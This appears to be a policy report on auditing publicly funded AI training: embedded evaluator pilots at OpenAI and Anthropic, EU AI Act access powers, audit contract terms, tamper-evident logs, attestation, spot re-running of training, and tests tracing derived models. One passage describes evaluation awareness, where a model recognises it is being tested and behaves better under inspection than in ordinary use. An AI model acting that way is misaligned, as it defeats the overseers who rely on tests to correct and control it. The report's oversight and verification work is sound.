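Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read selected safety evaluations. Transluce acknowledges that this is less access than an employee has. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although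 a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI turned down.

The limit on internal-only models would badly weaken a compute condition. If a developer has promised to publish its best model, an auditor has to be able to report that the developer is keeping a better one private.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.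 Even so, an engineer's account of a hidden breach would be hard to publish under this rule, because without other evidence Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm the account.

METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, so its work may be useful to OpenAI but isn't an audit. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

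### The European Commission's power to evaluate models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It normally starts by requesting documents. If those aren't enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a model with systemic risks, it can require access to the model and either evaluate it or appoint independent experts to do so.

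Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can request access to a model through an API (a connection for sending it queries automatically) or by other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention weights by name. The Commission must give reasons and a deadline with each request. The company can't veto what the Commission publishes, but officials must protect trade secrets.

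Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal. A company can avoid these powers only by staying out of the European market, which costs much more than renting chips from another supplier. The powers don't depend on a compute grant, so they don't weaken once the developer has used its GPU-hours.

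| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Offices, staff and internal tools, close to an employee's access | No company veto; redactions in defined categories | METR can object publicly but has no legal power |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff for four months | Redactions of confidential evidence; company must confirm staff statements | Apollo can report what it couldn't assess |
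| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and evaluations for six weeks | Redactions; no results on internal-only models | Appeal to executives and a board committee; public list of refusals |
| European Commission | Documents, then the model | Commission decides but must protect trade secrets | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; possible market restrictions |

A ministry can't rely on the European Commission alone to enforce its compute conditions. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate models to check compliance with the Act and to study systemic risks. It doesn't cover a developer's promise to a national government to keep its headquarters in the country or share revenue from later models. The Act also excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so the Commission may be unable to evaluate some privately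 held versions.

### An audit right for a trained model

A state that wants to check its own conditions therefore needs to write the right into the compute contract. A workable version might contain these terms:

1. The developer keeps a copy of the final model, several checkpoints (copies saved during training) and every later version that the contract covers.
2. Inspectors can query any of these versions as often as they need, with or without the product's filters, and can train a copy further to see what it is capable of. The weights stay on the developer's machines.
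3. Inspectors get workload logs directly from the computing centre as well as from the developer.
4. Inspectors choose which employees to interview, and speak to them without managers or company lawyers in the room.
5. The developer provides query access within five working days and records within ten, and opens its premises on two days' notice.
6. Inspectors publish a finding on each condition. The developer has 30 days to request redactions, and an arbitrator decides any dispute.
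7. The right lasts as long as the longest condition and for two years afterwards. It covers derivative models and successors.

The checkpoints matter because the finished product may not contain the evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Apollo also warns that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, it could pass an inspection and still break the condition in ordinary use, so inspectors should compare their results with records of real use.

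Interviews can reveal a breach that no document mentions, but only if inspectors talk to someone who knows about it. Suppose ten of a company's 200 employees know about a secret sale of the model weights. If inspectors pick fifteen people at random, about as many as METR interviewed at Anthropic, they have a 55 per cent chance of interviewing at least one of the ten. If only two founders know, the chance drops to 14 per cent. Inspectors can improve their chances by always interviewing the people who control access to the weights. Employees who lie to inspectors risk a penalty only if the contract or the law provides for one.

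This kind of audit is affordable. METR's assessment took about half a year of one person's working time. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year including overheads, the assessment would cost roughly $210,000, or 1 per cent of a $20 million compute grant. Five annual audits would cost about 5 per cent, excluding computing time. The state could set this money aside when it makes the award and pay the auditors from a central fund, as in Gujarat, so that the developer has no say over who returns the following year.

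The sanction for refusing an inspection needs the most careful drafting. A refusal is easy to notice, so the state doesn't have to raise the penalty to make up for a low chance of detection. But a guilty developer will compare the penalty for refusing with the penalty for what inspectors would find. A fine of 3 per cent would cost the large developer with $20 billion in annual revenue $600 million. If inspectors would otherwise prove a breach that carries the $1.67 billion sanction, refusing saves the developer more than $1 billion.

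The contract can close this gap by treating an unexplained refusal as evidence of the breach that inspectors were investigating. The developer would then have to prove its innocence or accept the full sanction. That would be harsh on a company that had lost its records by accident, so an arbitrator should first decide whether the refusal was deliberate. If some compute has not yet been released, the state can also withhold it until the inspection takes place, which is faster than a lawsuit.

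### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reason to worry about letting inspectors in, because a training method can be worth billions and an inspector who later joins a competitor will still know it. The EU's grant agreement addresses part of this problem by letting a company object to an outside expert who has a conflict of interest. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. A compute contract could bar inspectors from working for a rival for a year and compensate them for the restriction.

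Where inspectors read a company's documents can affect whether those documents become public. In the United States, records that a company gives to a federal agency generally fall under the Freedom of Information Act, subject to its exemptions, while records that stay under the company's control generally don't. Inspectors can therefore reduce the risk of disclosure by reading sensitive files at the company and taking away only their conclusions.

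Confidentiality should also be less of a problem for compute conditions than it was for METR's report. METR was estimating how fast a company's research was speeding up, and much of the evidence was a commercial secret. An inspector who checks whether a developer published its final weights can answer yes or no without revealing how the developer trained them. The unredacted evidence should still go to a public body outside the ministry, so that it can check the inspectors' work.

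Security is a stronger objection, because a stolen copy of the weights cannot be recovered. Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, and it believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. An auditor holding weights from several developers would be a more attractive target than any one developer. This risk is the main reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises. Inspectors may also need security clearance, but a government agency should vet them, since a company that approves its own inspectors can reject the best ones.

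In on-site testing, the developer runs the machine and could connect inspectors to a better-behaved model than the one it sells. A second team could check for this by buying access as an ordinary customer, asking the same questions and comparing the answers across a large sample. This works for products on public sale, but for a model that the developer uses only internally, inspectors would need some way to confirm which weights the machine is running.

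## Engineering tests: workload logs and verifiable training records

An inspector who tests a model on the developer's machines has to confirm that it is the model trained with the public compute. The computing centre that hosted the training can help by keeping records that the developer doesn't control. Large clusters already keep some of these records. Others require extra work during training, but with them an outsider can repeat part of the run and compare the results.

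### What a cluster already records

People who use a shared supercomputer submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues them and assigns chips to each one. The scheduler normally records each job's user, project, number and type of chips, start and end times, and whether it finished or crashed. The computing centre uses these records to deduct GPU-hours from a developer's allocation.

Nvidia's chips also report their utilization, memory use, power draw, temperature and data exchange with the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine such measurements once a second without measurably slowing the jobs. Network equipment can record how much data enters and leaves the machine, and the storage system can record when a program saves large files. A model with 30 billion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up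 60 gigabytes, so an outgoing transfer of that size soon after training could be the developer exporting its model, but it could also be someone copying a dataset.

Commercial cloud companies keep much the same information for billing and fraud detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates these records as usable for regulation today.

### From GPU-hours to operations

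GPU-hours give a rough idea of how much arithmetic went into a model:

operations = number of chips × seconds × top speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their top speed that the chips reach during training. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives all four numbers for a 1.61-billion-parameter language model that the company Gensyn trained. Gensyn used 48 Nvidia H100 chips for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, the chips could have done 1.15 × 10²³ operations. Utilisation was about 5 per cent, so they did about 5.8 × 10²¹.

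Utilisation was so low because Gensyn used software that makes every training step exactly repeatable. With ordinary software, the same number of chips reached 27 per cent utilisation, which would give about 3.1 × 10²² operations over 27.8 days. The scheduler's entries would be identical in both cases. Electricity use is also a poor guide, because Gensyn's chips drew about half of their maximum power, and anyone who assumed that operations rise in proportion to power would have overestimated the total tenfold.

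The training compute can also be estimated from the developer's description of its model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so 1.61 billion parameters and about 400 billion tokens give 3.9 × 10²¹ operations. That is a third less than the estimate from the chips, which is reasonable agreement for two rough methods.

The logged total is an upper limit on the training a developer could have done with the state's compute. The 1 million GPU-hours that Britain's Sovereign AI programme offers would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, about a seventh of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If a developer released a model that needed several times the total in its logs, the developer must have done some of the training elsewhere.

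But very different activities can produce the same total. The developer might have trained one large model or a hundred small ones, on licensed medical papers or on pirated books. The total also doesn't show what happened to the weights afterwards.

### Accounting for the hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a more thorough use of these totals, called compute accounting. The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. A verifier checks the entries, partly by re-running some of the declared work, and the operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The paper is about treaties, but the method also suits a compute grant. The developer would list its training runs, and the state would look for chip-hours that the listed runs don't account for.

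Even a small unexplained share of the compute can matter. If the declared runs account for 90 per cent of 1 million GPU-hours, the other 100,000 hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²³ operations at the same utilisation, enough to train a second model with 30 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens.

Honest developers also leave gaps. Gensyn, for example, lost 1.7 of its 29.5 days on the cluster to failures and other engineering problems. A dishonest developer could also understate its utilisation. If it claimed 5 per cent but reached 27 per cent, it could finish the declared run in less than a fifth of the hours and use the rest for something else. To detect this, the state has to know what utilisation is realistic for that model on that machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the open research problems.

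### Telling training from other work

Measurements from the chips can help show what kind of work they were doing. Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Some jobs trained AI models, some ran finished ones, and others did unrelated work such as scientific simulation or video processing. Their program could tell training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without access to code or data.

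In a compute grant for training, the state would use such a program to look for chips doing other work, such as serving paying customers, which some of Sarvam's critics suspected in the Token Factory dispute. The program failed to recognise 1.1 per cent of training runs and mistook 3.1 per cent of other work for training. If a developer ran 1,000 honest training jobs and 20 hidden commercial ones, the state would get about 30 alerts, of which 19 would be real. Officials could check that many by hand. The program was less accurate on jobs that the researchers had disguised, so a lack of alerts is weaker evidence of compliance when a developer may be hiding something.

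These readings come through the operator's own software. Saleh K. (2026) points out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that current GPUs provide little data an outsider can trust if the operator might tamper with it. This is a minor concern on a state-run supercomputer but a larger one in India, where private cloud companies run the subsidised chips. An inspector could instead measure the chips' electricity use with external equipment. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and used 930 five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. A training run spread over thousands of chips would be a much harder test.

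### Logs that nobody can quietly change

A log is weak evidence if an administrator can edit it after a dispute begins. A centre can make edits visible with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different code. The log then works as follows:

1. The centre adds to each new entry the hash of the entry before it.
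2. It signs the entry with a private key, so that others can check who wrote it.
3. Once a day, it sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as the national audit office.
4. In a dispute, an auditor recalculates the whole chain. If anyone has changed or removed an old entry, the result won't match the hash that the audit office holds.

This protects old entries, but it doesn't stop the centre from writing a false one in the first place.

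A training record extends the log to cover the inputs and results of training. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that creates such records automatically. The developer uploads its data, starting model and settings, and the platform does the training itself. It then hashes the inputs, the finished model and the performance results, adds a description of the software, and signs the record. In tests, the platform detected unauthorised changes to any of the recorded files.

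Creating the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, however long the training lasted. That was 3 per cent of the shortest run, which took 13 seconds, and less than 0.2 per cent of the longest, which took just under four minutes. These runs were tiny jobs on one consumer graphics card. Gensyn hashed the complete state of its much larger model after every step, which took about six seconds per step and slowed training by 22 per cent. Hashing every hundredth step would have slowed it by about 0.3 per cent, so the slowdown depends mostly on how often the centre hashes the model.

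The platform in Vandendriessche and colleagues' tests is trustworthy partly because it lets developers run only a few approved types of training, not their own code. A company that builds large language models would be unlikely to accept that restriction, since much of its advantage is in its own training code.

A simpler version, in which the centre only hashes the final weights before they leave the machine, would still be valuable. Anyone could later check a certificate such as "the files we published on 1 March are the final weights from this training run" by downloading the files, calculating their hash and comparing it with the centre's. Compressing the model or converting it to another format changes the hash, so the contract should require the developer to publish the exact files that were hashed.

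Hashes of training data are harder to use, because a hash doesn't reveal what a file contains. An inspector who wants to know whether a dataset included private medical records needs the dataset itself, and uses the hash to confirm that the developer handed over the right one. The contract therefore has to require developers to keep the data, and it has to treat deletion as a breach.

### Attestation, and how many chips it covers

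With attestation, some of the evidence comes from the hardware instead of the centre's staff. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a job starts, the hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The state checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved. If the approved software also hashes every dataset it reads and every checkpoint it saves, the state gets a training record without trusting whoever runs the machine.

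Nvidia offers attestation as part of confidential computing, a mode that encrypts a customer's data and code so that the data centre can't read them. This is attractive to developers because they could prove which program they ran without showing it to the centre's staff. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that it could also let their platform accept a wider range of code.

For a long time confidential mode was of little use for large models. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, wrote that it didn't yet support jobs that used several GPUs, and Ansari repeated this in April 2026. Newer chips have partly removed that limit. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, trained models in confidential mode on eight B200 chips in a single server. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026)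 reports that two groups of four B300 chips on the same server started up side by side and passed attestation. Nvidia says its latest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between them.

A training run on 1,000 chips would still need 14 of those racks, or 125 servers with eight chips each. On the B200 machines, confidential mode blocks the fast direct route between GPUs in different servers, so the data takes a slower route through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how much this would slow a large run. *The Serialized Bridge* also found that customers on the B300 machines couldn't attest the software that links the GPUs or the tables that route their data. A state could probably attest each server in a large run, but it would have to rely on the computing centre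 for evidence of how the servers worked together.

Training on eight chips took 11 to 13 per cent longer in confidential mode with the recommended settings. At that rate, a developer would need an extra $2.2 million to $2.6 million of compute to do $20 million worth of training. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed that confidential mode was secure. Ansari writes that researchers repeatedly found flaws in SGX, an earlier Intel technology of this kind. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes other ways to check training, calls attestation an important but incomplete safeguard because recent research has found remaining risks in trusted hardware.

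### Re-running parts of the training

Even a perfectly preserved record can describe training that never happened. On a public cluster the scheduler shows that the chips were busy, so a dishonest developer would probably do different work from what it recorded. It might train on data it had promised not to use, or spend a tenth of its hours on another product and fill the gap with invented results. A verifier can catch this by repeating parts of the run:

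1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one, it saves the model at the start and the end, along with the order in which it used the data.
2. It adds the hashes of these files to the log.
3. Once the log is complete, the state chooses some segments at random.
4. The developer hands over the files for those segments, and the state checks them against the hashes.
5. The state repeats the training from each starting point and compares the result with the recorded end.

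The state should also check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the last segment ends with the model the developer delivered. Otherwise the developer could present a genuine record of a different run.

Suppose the run has n segments and the state re-runs k of them. If only one segment is false, the chance of catching it is k/n. If a share s of the segments is false, each check misses with a probability of about 1 − s, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is about 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. For a run of 10,000 segments, the chances are:

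| False segments | 10 re-run | 29 re-run | 100 re-run | 300 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% of the run | 10% | 25% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% of the run | 65% | 95% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The chances in the lower two rows would be almost the same for a run ten times as long, so checking costs a smaller share of the training budget as models get bigger. Re-running 29 of 10,000 segments of a $20 million run would cost about $58,000, and re-running 300 would cost $600,000. In the earlier example, the start-up would comply if the state could seize its gain and sanctioned at least 57 per cent of breaches. Re-running ten segments would reach that rate if the breach affected a tenth of the run and every detected breach led to a sanction.

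*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on 1,620 training runs, some honest and some not. The researchers re-ran ten segments of each. When a tenth of a run was invented, 31 to 47 per cent of the runs passed, close to the 35 per cent that the formula predicts. When 30 per cent was invented, only 2 to 4 per cent passed. The method caught every run in which the researchers had corrupted the training data or the weight updates. It rejected no honest runs for two of the three model types and 4.4 per cent of them for the third.

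These models had at most 500,000 parameters, and one with 30 billion would be at least 60,000 times larger. The full procedure also took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained a complete model of its own for comparison. But most of the detection came from re-running segments of the training, which took less than 1.5 seconds per submission. A state could therefore avoid much of the computation, though it would still need to do some honest training on the same machines to learn how closely results normally match.

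Storage could be a bigger obstacle. For a model with 30 billion parameters, one checkpoint with everything needed to resume training takes up roughly 360 gigabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill 3.6 petabytes. Nguyen and colleagues reduce this by having the developer log its hashes at regular intervals. After each interval, the verifier chooses which segments to check, and the developer deletes the other checkpoints. The choices must not reveal how many checks are still to come, because a developer that knew the checks were over could invent the rest of its training record without being caught. The state could avoid this by giving every segment the same independent chance of selection, for example 3 per cent. The developer would then keep only about 3 per cent of the checkpoints, plus those from the current interval.

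### Why results don't match exactly

Two honest runs of the same segment usually differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training involves huge numbers of such additions, and different chips do them in different orders.

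The verifier can allow a small difference, as Nguyen and colleagues did. The allowance has to be large enough for honest developers to pass, which also gives dishonest ones some room to cheat. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a partly invented segment passed because the allowance was loose.

Gensyn removed the differences by fixing the order of every addition. Anyone can repeat any step of its training run on ordinary hardware, including some laptops, and should get exactly the same numbers. But training was about five times slower than with standard software, so $20 million of compute would buy only about $4 million worth of ordinary training. Donaghy and colleagues argue that every step must be checked exactly, because someone can plant hidden behaviour in a model with just a few pieces of data, which a random sample would probably miss. They hope many volunteers will each check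 a few steps and together cover the whole run.

For most compute grants, approximate checks of a random sample seem better. They are good at finding a developer that diverted a tenth of its compute, and the state has little reason to pay five times as much to rule out one altered step. A condition that bans a particular small dataset would be an exception.

Exact checking adds much less overhead for a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can reproduce a model's outputs exactly, without slowing the model down, in most setups on Nvidia hardware. The operator must record the chip type, the weights, the software versions and how it divided the work between chips. This could help an inspector check whether a developer kept a promise to run safety tests, because the inspector could repeat a sample of the tests and confirm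 that the answers came from the promised model.

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the developer saves checkpoints during training and a verifier re-runs some of the steps between them. Yonadav Shavit adapted it for regulation in 2023, proposing chips that would regularly save hashes of the weights for inspectors. Other researchers later found that a dishonest developer could forge some of the early records, so a state should have independent experts attack any new scheme before relying on it.

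### How ready these tools are

Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, from usable now to speculative. The ratings most relevant to a compute grant are:

| Tool | What it can show | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and billing records | Who used which chips, and for how long | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Whether the chips were training a model | Usable now if users cooperate |
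| On-site inspection | Which machines exist and who has them | Usable now |
| Attestation of training jobs | Which program ran | Needs research and development |
| Training records that others can re-run | How the developer made the model | Needs research and development |
| Operation counters built into chips | How much computing the chips did | Needs research and development |

Some of these ratings may already be too pessimistic, because tests of attestation on several Blackwell chips and the work by Gensyn and by Nguyen and colleagues came out later that year.

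In their study of international agreements, Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check what AI chips are doing. Three depend on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and could start with relatively little preparation. The other three use security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these technical methods until research has progressed substantially.

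They were considering governments that own the chips and are determined to hide what they do with them. A public computing centre faces an easier problem because the state or its contractor controls the building, power supply and network, and the developer is only a user. Logs and random re-runs that would be too weak for a treaty may therefore be good enough for a compute grant.

The most ambitious proposal, by Petrie and colleagues, would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that has access to all the data going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign statements about the chip's work, such as how much computing went into a model. If someone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The device could also encrypt a model's weights so that only other approved devices could run them.

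Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version would work, but warn that early ones may be less secure and support only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready for existing chips in less than two years. Ansari cites an estimate that security features built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. A government awarding compute today can't count on any of this.

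### What happens on private machines

A public cluster can log only its own machines, and later work such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can be small enough to do almost anywhere. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute of the original training. For a model that used 1 million GPU-hours, that would be less than 10,000 GPU-hours, or 64 chips running for less than a week. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting the chips would cost the developer less than $20,000.

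The contract could require the developer to keep the same signed logs on its private machines and give auditors access to them. This would help with a developer that mostly intends to comply, since its staff would have to falsify records to hide a breach. But the developer under suspicion would also be operating the machines that produce the logs. Rahman and Tajdari say their method works in that situation only if the hardware prevents the owner from switching off or altering the measurements, which today's chips don't guarantee. An inspector could bring external power sensors, but only to data centres the state knows about.

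A well-resourced developer may have dozens of data centres and accounts with several cloud companies. It could accurately log the workloads in one of these and train the commercial version in another. The state would then have to examine the finished product for signs that it was derived from the model in the public log.

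## Engineering tests: tracing later models to a publicly trained one

Suppose the start-up in the $20 million example publishes its model on time and admits every inspector. A year later it releases a second version, and its customers switch. If the contract covers only the weights from the publicly funded run, the start-up can keep version 2's weights secret and refuse to let inspectors examine them without breaching the contract. The public still has version 1, but by then few people want it. The computing centre's hash of version 1 can't show that version 2 was built from it, because any further training changes the hash.

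Even if the contract covers derivative models, the state still has to show that version 2 was derived from the publicly trained model. How easily it can do that depends mostly on how the developer made version 2.

### What survives from one model to the next

These are the usual routes to a new model, starting with the one that leaves the most evidence:

1. Further training. The developer continues from the old weights, and much of their structure stays in place.
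2. Merging. The developer averages the weights of several models. Each parent contributes only a share, so its trace is usually fainter.
3. Pruning or compression. The developer deletes parts of the model or stores its numbers less precisely. The remaining parts still match the original, but an inspector has to work out which parts to compare.
4. Training on the first model's outputs, known as distillation. A new model starts from random weights and learns to imitate the old one's answers. The two may behave alike, but they have no weights in common.
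5. Reuse of data, code and know-how. The new weights carry no reliable trace of the old ones, so the state needs documents or witnesses.

Distillation costs far more than further training if the developer trains the new model from scratch, but a well-resourced developer can afford it. Distillation is also hard to prove. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling the abilities of its model Claude. Beijing calls such accusations "groundless". A company that sells access to its model can search its records for suspicious customers, but no outside company has such records when a developer distils its own publicly trained model.

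### Comparing weights and activations

The most reliable tests need the weights of both models. One, from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how well their positions agree. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order. If two models started from separate random weights, similar units should share positions only by chance, whereas a fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's order.

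For unrelated models the pairing is a random shuffle, so the tester can calculate the exact probability, called the p-value, that a given level of agreement would occur by chance. Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models and identified all 69 related pairs. In their two main tests, the p-values for related pairs were too small for a computer to store as an ordinary number. One of the related models was Llemma, whose developers had trained Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training.

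The choice of threshold matters when a state tests many models. If it treated any p-value below 5 per cent as proof and tested 20 unrelated models, it would have a 64 per cent chance of making at least one false accusation. It can instead set the threshold at one in a billion and miss very few additional related models, because their p-values are usually far below that.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the tables that turn each token into a list of n numbers. Their test finds the rotation that best lines up the two tables. If the models are related, this rotation does little more than reorder the numbers, and the test gives a score c for how close it comes to that. For unrelated models, the chance of reaching a score of c is at most about

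p = n! × e^(−c²/2),

where n! is the number of possible reorderings. With n at 896, a score below about 102 is no evidence at all.

Zhang and Goldstein tried this on a small Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They replaced its vocabulary table with a blank one for a different vocabulary and trained the model further. After 1.6 billion tokens the score was 94.5, so the test found nothing. After 12 billion it was 325.9, which gives a p-value of about 10 to the power of −20,800. They could also identify which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had kept when it pruned the model to 1 billion parameters. The test doesn't require running either model, so an inspector could do it on the developer's premises without removing the weights.

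Other tests compare activations, the numbers a model produces internally while it processes a text. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes a single word so that a prompt contradicts itself, and records how each model shifts its attention between words. Models from the same family produce similar results. An inspector has to run both models and needs access to their internal workings.

### Tests that only query the model

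If the developer won't hand over the weights, the state can still send prompts to a model on public sale. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends up to 3,000 short random prompts to the models and compares the first token of their answers. Suppose the later model matches the publicly trained one on 40 per cent of prompts, while no unrelated model matches it on more than 25 per cent. With 3,000 prompts, that gap is far too large to be chance.

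In tests on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters, the method found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 per cent of its accusations were correct. When the tester was checking for a particular parent, as a state would, close to 100 per cent were correct. But two medical models may agree because they learned from similar texts, so the unrelated models used for comparison need to be medical too. When the method used only four comparison models, chosen at random, more than 90 per cent of its accusations were wrong in the more varied of two collections of models.

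A state that kept the order of the training data can use a stronger test, described in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than earlier text. The tester therefore measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage and checks whether it rises with the passage's position in the original run. Developers normally shuffle their data at random, so an unrelated model would not show this pattern.

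The effect is tiny, but it adds up over many passages. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and got a p-value of at most about one in 100 million for all but six. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for one family of models and 5 million for the other, which would cost $50 at $10 per million tokens.

Some services reveal the probability of each token, while others return only text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses this difference to define two levels of access. Kuditipudi and colleagues can estimate the probabilities from text. *Stemma* (2026) needs probabilities from the original model but only text from the suspected model, which would suit a state that holds a copy of the original.

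| Test | Access to the later model | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights; activations for some versions | 210 pairs, 69 of them related | Found all 69 |
| Zhang and Goldstein | Weights | LeaFBench | Classified every pair correctly |
| REEF, an earlier method | Activations | LeaFBench | Found 63% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities or text | Over 40 fine-tuned models | Strong evidence for all but six |
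| Nikolić and colleagues | Text | Over 600 models | Found 80–90% of derived models |

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes LeaFBench, a shared test set of 149 models and deployments built from seven base models. It includes fine-tuned, merged and distilled models. *SetPrint* (2026) compares how two models' answers change when the tester alters the same questions. It did better on LeaFBench than the other query-only, training-free methods it was compared with. Deliberate disguise lowers the accuracy of these tests.

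The state could also require the developer to plant a mark in the model during the public run. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes an owner's identity in a pattern in the model's answers. Almost all of that pattern survived fine-tuning on three common datasets, and it also held up well under moderate pruning.

### What a match proves

A match in the weights shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Suppose a developer uses a public compute grant to train its private model further, then later builds version 2 from the original private model. Version 2 gained nothing from the public compute, but a weight test would still link it to the publicly trained model. Zhu and colleagues count two models with a common ancestor as related, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet reconstruct family trees.

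The test based on training order could probably separate these cases, because only a model trained in the public run, or one that learned from such a model, could reflect the order of that run's data. The computing centre should also keep a copy or hash of the model the developer brought in.

Random starting weights can cause a similar confusion. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) found that a signature from the random starting weights survives training, and that training two models on identical data in the same order doesn't give them the same signature. A developer that used the same random seed and design for two separate projects could therefore appear to have reused trained weights when it hadn't. Using a new seed for the public run avoids this problem.

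### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public accusation in 2025 suggests how developers might contest this kind of evidence. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025). The paper argued that the Chinese company Huawei had built its model Pangu Pro MoE by enlarging Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and training it further. Huawei's *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a design in which only a small part of the model processes each token.

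The method measures how widely the weights in four attention matrices are spread in each layer, which gives four curves per model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also matched several models to parent models that their developers had acknowledged.

Huawei denied the claim the next day. Its research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei replied that it had properly licensed and marked all its open-source components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.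 The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

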